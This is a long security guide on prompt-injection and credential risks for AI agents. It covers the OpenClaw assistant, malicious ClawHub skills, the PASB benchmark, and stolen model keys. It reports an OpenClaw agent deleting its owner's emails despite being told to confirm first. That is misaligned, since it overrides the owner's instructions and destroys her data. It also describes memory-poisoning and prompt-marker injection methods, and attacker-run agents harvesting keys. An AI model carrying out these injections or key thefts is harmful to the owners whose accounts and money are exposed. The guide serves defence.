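An exposure is one occasion when the agent reads hostile text. With p at 0.09%, the chance of at least one successful attack is 0.9% after ten exposures, 8.6% after a hundred, and about 59% (1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰) after a thousand.

Measured results don't follow this formula. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 38% of cases, but the measured figure was 20.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 99% after a hundred attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Some scenarios are much harder to break than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one tend to keep failing.

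The formula can also give an answer that is far too low. Suppose one attack design in a thousand works 90% of the time and the rest never work, so that the average is again 0.09%. An attacker who picks one design at random and sends it a thousand times has about a 0.1% chance of success, but an attacker who has already found the working design has a 90% chance with the first email. He can also use it on everyone who runs the same model with a similar setup, so many builders could suffer losses at around the same time.

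Builders don't know n either. A developer can count the emails and issues her agent reads, but nearly all of them are harmless, and she may never see the web pages it opens. A failed attack may leave no sign she would notice. The number also depends on what other people decide to do, since someone who targets her project can send fifty hostile issues in a day. The 59% shows that a small rate can add up, but it isn't a forecast for her own agent.

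### Design rules and what they cost

Willison advises people who combine ready-made tools to avoid having all three parts of the trifecta in one agent. Removing any one part helps, but each removal limits the agent in a different way.

To keep out untrusted content, the developer can read each issue herself and give the agent only what it needs. This would have stopped the attack in Invariant Labs' demonstration, but it gives up most of the benefit of an agent that handles issues or support email. Removing all untrusted content is barely practical for a coding agent, because documentation and the files in outside packages are also untrusted.

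Removing private data leaves a hijacked agent with less to steal. In *Read, write, execute, regret*, the engineer Martin Kiesel (2026) explains that he runs Claude Code on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with only a model key and a token for a code server he controls. He reviews the agent's changes on his main computer and uploads them to GitHub himself. This setup requires him to maintain a second machine and move code on and off it, and the agent can't investigate faults that appear only in live customer data. Kiesel acknowledges that the agent can still send sensitive text to the model provider.

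Cutting off an email agent's outside communication can make it much safer. Fowler describes someone who gives an agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection. The agent writes draft replies to a plain text file, where formatting can't hide instructions from the person reviewing them. It can't confirm a meeting or answer a customer overnight. Fowler accepts that this makes the agent far less capable, but thinks that may be necessary to reduce the risk. The person sending the drafts still has to notice if one contains something it shouldn't.

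In 2025 Meta proposed a broader version of the trifecta called the Agents Rule of Two. An agent should have no more than two of these three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision. Because the third ability includes changing things, the rule covers a case the original trifecta leaves out, in which a stranger tricks an agent into deleting a database.

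The rule restricts the tasks that people most want to automate. A support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their payments and issues refunds needs all three abilities, so a person would have to approve its refunds. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives little reason to expect that person to check carefully if there are many refunds to approve.

The rule also depends on an accurate count. Cline's issue-sorting agent might have passed if judged by its GitHub permissions, because it processed strangers' text and could write to issues but had read-only access to code that was already public. However, it could also reach a model key, and the shared cache gave it a path to the publishing tokens. A builder has to count everything the agent can reach through its shell, including other jobs that will run files it leaves behind.

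Using separate agents for reading and acting can keep hostile text away from powerful tools. One agent reads the issue, has no tools, and may return only an issue number and a category from a fixed list. A second agent with tools receives only those two values. An injection might then produce the wrong category, but it couldn't pass on a command. If the first agent returns a free-text summary, the summary can carry hostile instructions to the second agent, and the separation protects much less.

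This arrangement suits sorting and routing but is much less useful for fixing bugs, because the second agent needs the error message and the user's description, which are both free text. It also takes some programming. Willison says the published designs for containing injection help people who write their own applications, but not those who connect existing tools.

Limiting each token to one repository is a cheaper defence. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a token limited to the game's repository couldn't have opened the private ones. Invariant Labs recommends software it sells, which restricts an agent to one repository per session, and argues that ordinary token limits are too rigid. They may be too rigid for a company with hundreds of repositories, but a builder with three can create a token for each.

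She will lose some convenience when a change to a shared library also requires a change to the website that uses it, and she will have more tokens to renew. The limit doesn't protect secrets stored in the same repository, or data the agent can reach through another connection such as email. It also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Cline, which stayed within one repository from the malicious issue to the publishing token.

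### When the remaining risk is tolerable

Builders can reasonably object to these rules now that attacks succeed less often. Any outside text carries some risk, and people already accept the risk that an employee will click on a bad link. If the best models now resist nearly all known attacks, a rule that makes an agent half as useful may do more harm than the attacks would.

Some evidence supports this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In June, Willison (2026) discussed an email-connected assistant running the older Claude Opus 4.6 that leaked nothing in 6,000 attempts. Schneier holds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. In February, Fowler hadn't heard of any major breach caused by an agent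 handling email, though he warned that attackers might not have started trying.

The reply seems right for a task with a small worst case. Suppose a builder's agent meets ten hostile messages a year, each with a 0.09% chance of success, and the worst outcome would cost her $2,000 to repair. The expected loss is about $18 a year, which wouldn't justify even half an hour of prevention work at $60 an hour. If a successful attack could instead expose her customers' records and cost $100,000, the expected loss is about $900 a year, and much of it would fall on her customers.

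One new technique could overturn the attack rate behind both results, so the size of the worst case is a better guide than the probability. Despite the 6,000 failed attempts, Willison advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If an agent can only put one of five labels on public issues, even daily hijacking would leave the builder with only some labels to correct.

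## OpenClaw, an agent that runs with its owner's accounts

The unauthorised Cline release in February 2026 installed OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that acts through its owner's accounts. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger said he built it to "manage his digital life" (Fortune, 2026). It can keep a calendar, browse the web, shop, read files, write emails and send WhatsApp messages. Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later.

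Once its owner connects a mailbox, OpenClaw has the whole lethal trifecta. It also keeps running between requests and remembers earlier ones.

### The parts and where people run them

The owner writes to OpenClaw in a chat app. According to the tutorial site freeCodeCamp, a background program called the gateway receives the message, checks who sent it, passes it to the agent and manages sessions.

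| Part | What it does | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives requests and passes them to the agent | Give the agent orders as its owner |
| Messaging channels | Connect the agent to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services | Read chats and write in the owner's name |
| Memory files | Keep notes and past conversations for later sessions | Learn private details or plant instructions |
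| Skills | Add new abilities | Run code with the agent's access |
| Stored credentials | Let the agent use its model, mailbox and other services | Use those accounts from another machine |

OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* says that one folder contains a database that holds login tokens for connected services as plain text. It advises owners to treat the folder and its backups as credentials. If a builder copies the folder to a shared drive, everyone with access to the drive gets her agent's logins.

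An assistant that answers at any hour needs a computer that stays on. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Cruz mentions people running it on old laptops, Raspberry Pis, Mac minis bought for the purpose, and cloud servers that rent for about $5. A machine at home usually sits behind a router that blocks incoming connections, but a rented server usually has a public address, so one wrong setting can open it to anyone on the internet.

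Cruz quotes Steinberger's own warning: "Most non-techies should not install this."

### One trusted operator per gateway

As of May 2026, OpenClaw's security documentation assumed one trusted operator per gateway. The gateway checks whether a sender may use the agent but doesn't give each sender separate permissions, so anyone who may message the agent can direct it to do anything its tools allow.

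Suppose a four-person company puts an OpenClaw bot in its Slack workspace and connects it to the founder's mailbox. A freelancer joins the workspace and asks the bot what the company pays its other freelancers. The bot searches the mailbox and tells her. The gateway recognises her as an allowed sender and the agent uses the founder's mail token, so she gets the information without breaking into anything. If she pastes in a customer's message that contains hidden instructions, those instructions also reach an agent with the founder's access.

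Giving each person a separate conversation helps with privacy, but they still share the same permissions. According to the documentation, a company bot is acceptable if its users all trust each other and it handles only business matters. For other groups, the documentation recommends separate gateways with separate credentials.

By September, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* had widened the assumption to "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". The new wording fits how small teams work, but it doesn't make sharing safer. The document also states that an agent running outside a sandbox can, by default, read and search the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway. If the founder runs a private agent beside the Slack bot, the freelancer may be able to read the private agent's conversations through the bot.

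Small companies rarely decide formally whom they trust. They add people to Slack for other reasons, and each new person may be able to use the bot's authority.

### How gateways ended up on the internet

On 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from the agent's configuration, and also used the agent's chat to gain full control of its container, the isolated environment in which it ran. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated this case and three others.

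SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, blamed OpenClaw's defaults. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) repeats SecurityScorecard's claim that the control page accepts connections from every network "out of the box". According to OpenClaw's documentation, the page accepts connections only from the same computer by default.

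Both descriptions are accurate, but for different ways of installing OpenClaw. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an independent check of the company's claims against OpenClaw's code, found that the ordinary installation was local by default, but the Docker installation, which runs the software in a container, was not. OpenClaw's own Docker page confirms that the setup script opens the gateway to the network. This normally exposes the gateway only to other devices in the house if it runs on a home computer, but can expose it to the whole internet if it runs on a rented server.

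OpenClaw warns that Docker routes its traffic past some ordinary firewall rules, so a builder may believe she has closed a port that is still open. She can check by trying to open the control page from her phone with Wi-Fi turned off.

Many owners also opened the gateway themselves. Cruz explains that the setup program asks where the gateway should listen, and that people who want access from anywhere choose the wider setting. They then get an error message that the connection isn't secure. Some get past it by turning off a check on the device's identity. Others set up a reverse proxy, a program that passes outside requests to the gateway. The gateway then treated those requests as local, which could let strangers in without a password.

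The defaults therefore explain some of the exposure, but nobody has published how many gateways were exposed because of Docker and how many because of their owners' choices. Much of the exposure was also unnecessary, because the gateway generally makes its own outgoing connections to chat services. An owner who only wants to message her assistant from a phone doesn't need to put its control page online.

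### From 21,000 to 135,000

Published counts of exposed instances, meaning running copies of OpenClaw that a scanner could reach, vary widely. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, found about 21,000 at the end of January. Two weeks later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported SecurityScorecard's count of more than 135,000. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a blog post based on a query of Censys' data, gives 63,000. Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* gives a higher number still.

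| Scanner | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with a Moltbot or Clawdbot title |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances across daily scans of the default port |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 40,214 | Matches on page icons, security certificates and domain records |
| SecurityScorecard | By 12 February | Over 135,000 | The company's later running total |
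| Shodan, searched by Flare | 18 February | Over 312,000 | Machines with the default port open, whatever they ran |
| Censys data, searched by CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Services that Censys had identified as OpenClaw |

Censys' January search left out pages titled "OpenClaw", so it probably missed the newest installations. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses, so its count isn't a count of machines. Its total then more than tripled to 135,000 within days. New installations can explain part of the increase, but the company had only just begun scanning and was probably still finding older ones. If the total also included instances that had gone offline, 135,000 may never have been online at once.

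CyberDesserts compares counts of 135,000 and 63,070 exposed instances and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%. The counts come from different scanners, so we can't tell from them whether exposure fell. Censys' own counts nearly tripled between January and March, but its two searches also used different methods. The safest conclusion is that tens of thousands of instances were reachable throughout the period.

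Reachable instances have not necessarily been compromised. Censys found that most of the pages it reached still asked for a token, but this is weaker protection than it sounds, because Bitsight found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances, or 32% of those it counted, as vulnerable to takeover, though SiliconANGLE also reports that 63% were exploitable. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* later put the share vulnerable to takeover at 35.4%.

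Another 549 instances matched records of earlier breaches. SiliconANGLE takes this as a sign that intruders had already compromised some of those environments. The matches don't show that the intruders got in through OpenClaw, and on rented servers the breach could have involved a previous user of the address.

Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy gateway and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers ignored the agent and tried to bypass the gateway's login.

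### A takeover with one click

Restricting the gateway to local connections didn't protect owners from the software vulnerability CVE-2026-25253. If an owner followed a malicious link, her browser sent the attacker the gateway's login token. Because the browser ran on her computer, the attacker could use it to connect to the gateway locally. He could then turn off the agent's confirmation requests, escape its sandbox and run commands on the computer. MITRE says the whole attack took milliseconds.

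Techzine gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed it on 29 January. MITRE's case is dated 1 February, so owners who updated promptly had the fix before the attack became widely known. But in SecurityScorecard's scan, 78% of instances still carried one of the project's two earlier names, which suggests that most of them lacked the fix.

ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026) says that more than 15,000 exposed instances were open to this attack. That count leaves out unpatched gateways that scanners couldn't see, which were also vulnerable because the attack came through the owner's browser.

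Updating closes the flaw but doesn't cancel a stolen token. An owner who ran an older version should replace the gateway's token, then check that the old one no longer works. If she thinks someone else used the old token, she should also replace the credentials stored in OpenClaw's folder, including her model key, which a thief can use at her expense.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there, according to the title of a report that the SANS Internet Storm Center listed in early February. ClawSpiral gives the marketplace's total as 2,857 skills, which makes about 12% of them malicious.

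A builder who installed five skills at random would have had about a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Owners don't choose at random, so their actual risk may have been lower if they avoided the worst skills, or higher if those skills promised something attractive. Fortune (2026) describes 14 fake skills that appeared within days and infected the computers that ran them. They posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency, which attract people who are likely to have money worth stealing.

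Popularity is poor evidence that a skill is safe. In a demonstration that MITRE investigated, researchers hid a malicious instruction in a skill and exploited weaknesses in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy. It passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.

A malicious skill can contain harmful code or plain-language instructions for the agent to do something harmful. OpenClaw now scans plugins, which are add-ons to the gateway, for dangerous code before installing them and blocks the most serious findings by default. A code scan is less likely to catch an instruction to send the owner's files to a "backup service". CyberDesserts cites a finding by the security company Snyk that 36% of skills carried a prompt injection risk. That category is much broader than deliberate malice, so the figure doesn't contradict Koi's 12%.

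A builder who needs a simple skill can ask her agent to write one, then read it herself. This takes longer than downloading one, but a short set of instructions for formatting invoices is easy to check.

### Instructions that stay in memory

OpenClaw saves information between sessions so its owner doesn't have to repeat herself. MITRE found in February that it stored text from web pages, skills and its owner in the same way, with no expiry date and no record of how much to trust each source.

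Suppose a builder asks her agent to summarise a web page about tax rules. The page contains a hidden instruction to remember that her accountant has a new email address. The agent saves this as a note and gives her a good summary. Three weeks later, she asks it to send her financial accounts to the accountant. The agent finds the note and sends them to the attacker. A filter that examined only that day's incoming text would find nothing wrong, because her request is harmless and the hostile page is no longer in the prompt.

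In a test, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer tricked the model into running a script by using a web page that imitated the special markers that separate parts of a prompt. The script wrote instructions into the agent's future system prompts, so the agent kept taking new commands from a remote server. OpenClaw now removes many such markers from outside content, but a page can still try to trick the model with ordinary sentences, like the one about the accountant.

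An intruder can also leave a scheduled job behind. OpenClaw's documentation warns that its scheduling tool can create jobs that keep running after the conversation ends, and recommends denying that tool to any agent that reads untrusted content.

An attacker's changes to the agent's memory files or scheduled jobs may remain after the owner updates the software or starts a new conversation. After an attack, the owner has to inspect the files and jobs or restore them from an earlier copy. Keeping the memory files under version control makes this easier, because the owner can see which lines were added and when. The agent shouldn't be able to alter that history.

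### What the PASB benchmark measured

In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present PASB, a benchmark that measures attacks on personal agents, and use it to test OpenClaw. They chose 131 real skills that could do damage if misused, such as sending email, transferring cryptocurrency or resetting passwords. In the main test, the agent began a harmless task, and the first tool returned hostile text with an instruction to call one of those skills next. The attack counted as successful if the agent made that call.

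They also wrote 160 memory tests, 40 for each combination of reading or changing the agent's short-term or long-term memory. The table gives results for the strongest of their five tool attacks and for changing long-term memory. For each, it shows the more effective of the two defences they tried, both of which add protective text to the prompt.

| Model | Tool attack | Tool attack, with defence | Memory change | Memory change, with defence |
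|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.8% | 22.0% | 71.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 20.1% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7% | 17.1% | 60.4% | 17.3% |

Long-term memory was easier to attack than short-term memory for every model, with or without a defence. The attacker in the memory-change tests addressed the agent directly, so the results apply most closely to attacks by someone who is allowed to message a shared bot, and less closely to attacks through hidden instructions on a web page.

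All three models were old by 2026, and the rates are probably much too high for an owner who uses one of the best current models. They may be more accurate for someone who runs an older or cheaper model. The paper also labels its results as simulated and doesn't report how many times each test was run, so small differences between the models mean little.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, smaller models are easier to hijack, but the smallest model tested here resisted best. Its low attack success rate may reflect a lack of ability rather than caution, and an agent that can't carry out an attacker's task may also fail at its owner's.

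### Stopping an agent from a phone

OpenClaw can do serious damage even when no one is attacking it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Yue said the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it had to summarise the conversation to make room, and she believed her instruction was lost in the summary. Anthropic warns that Claude Code has the same weakness, so her explanation is plausible, though only a log of the prompts could confirm it.

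She could message the agent from her phone but couldn't reliably switch it off. A message such as "stop" may wait until the agent finishes what it is doing, or the model may process it and continue anyway. A stop command that the gateway handles directly should work better, but it still requires the gateway to respond.

An owner can instead withdraw the agent's access at the mail provider, which she can usually do from a phone. This protects the mailbox even if the gateway has frozen, but the agent can still use its other accounts. To stop everything, she has to shut down the machine. A cloud company's control panel normally lets her do this from anywhere, while a computer at home needs remote access or a plug she can switch off over the internet. She should test whichever method she chooses while the agent is running a harmless task.

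Even a good off switch may be used too late. If an agent deletes two emails a second and its owner takes five minutes to notice, 600 are gone before she tries to stop it. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions, but the agent then couldn't have tidied the mailbox.

### Fixes and the case for separate accounts

OpenClaw has fixed much of what researchers found in January. Earlier versions could run with no login, but the first version under the new name removed that option. People who message the agent for the first time must now wait for its owner's approval. An audit command checks for open gateways and other risky settings. The gateway also checks for signs that a request that appears local came through a proxy.

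Other defaults still favour convenience. In September 2026 the agent could run commands on its host without asking permission, and the Docker setup still opened the gateway to the network. According to the May documentation, the sandbox is off unless the owner turns it on. OpenClaw describes the lack of approval prompts as a deliberate choice for a trusted operator, and it doesn't treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past one of the software's own controls. This is consistent with its advice to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and it leaves the owner to limit what a manipulated agent can do.

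People who defend running OpenClaw say an owner can limit the damage from a hijacked agent by giving it a separate machine and separate accounts. OpenClaw's guidance for company bots recommends both, and warns against signing the machine in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager. An attacker who takes over such an agent gets the agent's own mailbox and a few shared files, and can't use that mailbox to reset the owner's passwords.

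This is a strong argument, but most of the benefit comes from using separate accounts. A separate machine protects the files, server keys and browser logins on the owner's main computer, but not the online accounts she connects to the agent. For example, Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini and still reached her real inbox.

Separate accounts make the agent less useful because it can't open and sort its owner's mailbox. The owner can forward selected messages to the agent's own address and share one calendar instead of her whole account. The forwarded messages may still contain hostile instructions, but an agent that follows them has much less to reveal or delete. Security researcher O'Reilly told 404 Media that there will always be a trade-off between capability and risk, and advised against giving an agent access to everything just because it is convenient.

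For a builder who wants reminders, research and draft replies, forwarding a few messages a day is a minor inconvenience. If she wants an agent to run her whole inbox, running the agent on a separate machine won't change the main risk, and she needs a copy of her mail that the agent can't delete.

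## A stolen model key and $600,000 of usage

A model key lets a program send requests to a model provider and charge them to the key's owner. In March 2026 someone stole one from METR, the research organisation that ran the trial of experienced developers, and used it for three weeks. At normal prices the usage would have cost about $600,000.

### How the key got out

METR (2026) published its account of the theft on 31 August. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, through a web app reachable from the internet and protected by a Google login. The app was vibe-coded, meaning an AI wrote it from a person's descriptions. Code written this way often gets little review.

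The login failed open, meaning it let everyone in when something went wrong. A check that fails closed lets nobody in instead. METR doesn't publish the faulty code, but suppose an app reads its list of permitted users from a settings file, and an update moves the file. If the code refuses anyone who isn't on the list, the owner can't get in either and soon notices. If the code checks the list only when it finds one, the app lets everyone in and looks the same as before to its owner.

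METR's server stayed open for several days. A builder can check for this fault by opening her dashboard in a private browser window, where she isn't logged in, and repeating the test after every change to the app. If only she uses the dashboard, it's safer to keep it off the public internet and reach it through a private network.

METR suspects that the attacker found the server through certificate transparency logs. A website needs a certificate before browsers will connect to it securely, and the organisations that issue certificates record each one, with the site's name, in public logs. Anyone can search these logs for new sites with words such as "agent" in their names, so an attacker can find a site even if its owner has told nobody the address.

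Once inside, the attacker asked an agent for its model key, and the agent gave it to him. The app let him instruct the agent as its owner would, so he didn't need a prompt injection. He also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to a server's command line, so that he could return even if METR fixed the login. A more cautious model probably wouldn't have protected the model key, because someone with that much control of a server can usually read the secrets stored on it.

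The SSH key also made the cleanup harder. If METR had put a new model key on the same server, the attacker could have taken that one too. METR shut the server down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It found no sign that the attacker had got any further.

### Three weeks without anyone noticing

METR runs large evaluations of AI models, so heavy usage and strange error messages were normal there. Not all staff could see on the usage dashboard when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding its rate limits. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. The developer bore the cost of the stolen usage, which was probably lower than $600,000 because that figure is what the credits would have been worth to a customer.

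When this happened, the organisation was sending logs from most of its platforms to a central system for detecting intruders, as METR (2026) had described in February.

Most builders spend so little on models that a theft should be obvious to anyone who checks their spending. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. In February a thief used its Google key to run up $82,314 in charges in roughly two days, more than 450 times its usual monthly spending. If the company had waited for its monthly bill, the thief could have continued for weeks.

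A builder can also look for usage that her own product couldn't have produced. In *Key leak + $650 third-party Opus usage Fin can't escalate*, a post on DEV Community, a developer describes losing about $650 within 48 hours. The developer's app used only Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models, but the thief used Opus, partly while the developer was asleep.

That key had leaked through the developer's website. The site was built with Vite, which packages code for the browser and includes any setting whose name begins with "VITE_". The developer had given the key such a name, so every visitor's browser received it. Another builder reports the same kind of leak in *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a post on Google's developer forum. The usual remedy is to keep the key on a server that calls the model on the visitor's behalf. That server also needs a login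 or a request limit. Otherwise, strangers can use the model through it without seeing the key.

### What a $200 cap would have done

A spending cap is a limit, enforced by the provider, that stops usage at a set amount. An alert only reports that spending has reached an amount. METR's figures show how much this difference can cost:

- $600,000 ÷ 21 days ≈ $28,600 a day
- $28,600 ÷ 24 hours ≈ $1,190 an hour
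- $200 ÷ $1,190 an hour ≈ 0.17 hours, or about ten minutes

A daily cap of $200 would have stopped the thief after about ten minutes each day and limited the total to $4,200. An alert set at $200 would have gone out at the same moment, but if the recipient had slept for the next eight hours, the thief would have spent another $9,500. These figures assume a steady rate of spending because METR gives no daily breakdown, and the thief may have started slowly.

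A builder who spends $180 a month could set a monthly cap of $400 and rarely reach it. At the average rate in the Mexican company's case, about $1,700 an hour, a thief would hit that cap in about 14 minutes. METR couldn't have used such a low cap, since the cap would have stopped its evaluations. METR also says it had no way to put a spending limit on keys like this one, and it has since added alerts where possible.

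A cap can also cut off paying customers if a thief uses it up or the product suddenly becomes popular. Where the provider allows it, a builder can reduce this risk by putting her product and her coding agent in separate projects with separate caps, so that a thief who steals the agent's key from her laptop can't use up the product's budget.

The thefts reported in 2026 only partly show which major providers enforce spending caps on individual accounts. The developer who lost $650 to Opus usage afterwards set what they call a hard cap of $30 a month on their Anthropic account. In the $6,000 case, Google suspended the project automatically, but only after the spike. One developer received spending alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the night of the OpenCode breach described below, so all three offer them.

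A setting called "budget" or "limit" may be a cap or only an alert. A builder can find out which by setting it to a dollar or two, spending that amount and checking whether the provider refuses further requests. The provider may take a while to refuse them, because usage records can lag behind usage. Where a provider sells prepaid credit, turning off automatic top-ups should work much like a cap.

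Caps also limit what a builder's own agent can spend by mistake. For example, an agent left running overnight might keep trying to fix a test that can't pass. If it calls the model every 20 seconds at 50 cents a call, it spends $90 an hour, or $720 in eight hours. The builder probably wouldn't see an alert until morning, but a $50 cap would stop the agent after about 33 minutes.

### A market in stolen access

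Stolen model access is easy to resell, because the buyer needs only a web address to send requests to. Willison (2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation of resellers, mostly in China, who pool keys from various sources and sell access at a large discount. Some get access without stealing keys, by abusing free trials, paying with stolen credit cards or routing requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots.

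METR doesn't say, and may not know, what the thief did with the access. If the thief resold it at a fifth of the normal price, the $600,000 of usage would have brought in $120,000, with no model costs to cover.

The trade is at least two years old. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes a decoy that the security company Permiso set up in 2024, in which intruders used Amazon credentials to run sexual role-play chatbots. The trade seems to have grown since then. Google's threat researchers published findings on 8 September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that they saw more people trying to buy AI accounts during the year and more people selling them, and that the average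 advertised price per account more than doubled. If both supply and prices rose, demand probably grew faster than supply. But advertised prices aren't sale prices, and sellers may have been offering more expensive kinds of account.

Google's researchers also found a server where someone had collected more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services, with a dashboard for checking which ones worked. They warn that password-stealing malware now looks for the configuration files of AI development tools, where many builders keep their model keys.

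Amazon described a more automated operation in November. Its security team runs decoy servers, and between 3 October and 5 November, as Moses writes on the company's security blog, these captured requests from attackers' AI agents that included the agents' own working notes. The agents ran on Artex, an open-source framework for security testing. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* sets out how the main campaign worked:

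1. The agents looked for AI software that was open to the internet. Their targets included LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several model providers, and Dify, a tool for building AI apps.
2. They extracted the model keys stored in it.
3. They tested each key and graded it by what it could reach.
4. They added the working keys to a shared pool, which paid for the model usage of the agents searching for more keys.

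The operators therefore paid little or nothing to search another site. Amazon's evidence comes from the agents' own records, and Amazon cautions that the agents didn't necessarily break into every target they listed.

The methods were mostly familiar and included default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files, according to the Columbus Post. A gateway can keep the real model key away from an agent, which would have stopped METR's agent from revealing it. But a gateway that strangers can reach exposes every key inside it, so a builder who runs one should allow connections only from her own machines.

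Cybernews reports that the operators told their agents to prioritize companies' live sites over personal projects. That is mildly reassuring for builders, but small companies' live sites are also in the priority group, and the agents can search more of the lower-priority targets as each search gets cheaper.

Thieves can find and use an exposed key quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that six rented machines took 53 planted Amazon credentials from decoy servers over six days. Within about ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried the credential on the cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family. hrbrmstr, a security researcher, suggests that this may have been a test before resale, though the thief might also have wanted the usage or been checking what else the credential could do. A builder who accidentally publishes a key has to revoke it, because deleting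 the file an hour later won't help.

Amazon's wider decoy data, published on 3 December, are consistent with this. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software on the decoys rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. One attacker can make thousands of attempts, so the figures don't show that nine times as many builders lost keys. The time to first visit is more useful. Half of the new AI decoys were visited within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) calls this visit an attack, but Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) calls it a contact, which could be no more than a scan. Even so, a builder who puts a dashboard online in the morning and waits until the afternoon to add a login may be too late.

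### When another company holds the keys

METR's key was on a server its own researcher controlled, whereas the developers who lost keys in the OpenCode breach in October 2026 had given theirs to another company. OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent and runs Console, an online service that stores a team's model keys so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. This is a sensible way to share a key, but one break-in can expose many customers at once.

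Someone broke into OpenCode's systems on the night of 16 October. The company disclosed the breach the next day and said it had affected 1.4% of Console users. In an email to those users, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), OpenCode said the intruder had reached an old system that it was shutting down. The agent wasn't affected, because keys that developers use with it directly never reach the company.

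The number of people the 1.4% represents is unclear. OpenCode claims about 13 million monthly users overall, but Console may have far fewer.

Affected users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag (2026). Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) includes a post by developer Chris Sinco, who was lucky to still be awake when his alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all went off. Anthropic and Google disabled the keys they believed were exposed, and OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to restore access and refund the stolen credits to its API customers.

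OpenCode linked the breach to a "large scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on many of another model's answers. AI researcher Nathan Lambert asked why stealing keys should count as distillation and how the usage was related to training a model.

His doubt seems reasonable. A burst of requests on stolen keys could come from someone collecting training data, from a reseller's customers or from both. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* explains that the two can overlap because middlemen who resell access may also log the prompts and answers that pass through their servers. Someone would need to see the requests or know where the answers went to tell the difference. OpenCode has published neither, and it hasn't explained how the intruder got in or how it stored the keys.

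An app needs its model key wherever it runs, so hosting companies can lose keys in the same way. OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident database, describes a breach at a Taiwanese cloud platform that exposed its customers' stored keys. The customers lost money when thieves used those keys.

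A builder can't inspect an old system at OpenCode or Zeabur, but she can create a separate key for each service, so that she can trace a stolen key to its service and revoke it without breaking anything else. She can also revoke a key when she stops using the service, because it may otherwise remain in a system that nobody maintains. A usage cap at the model provider still works after the key is stolen from the host.

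The security company Safeguard advised OpenCode users to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, so that their products would keep running. That is good advice if nobody has misused the old key yet. If a thief is already using it, it is better to revoke it first, because each hour it stays active could cost more than the product earns in a month.

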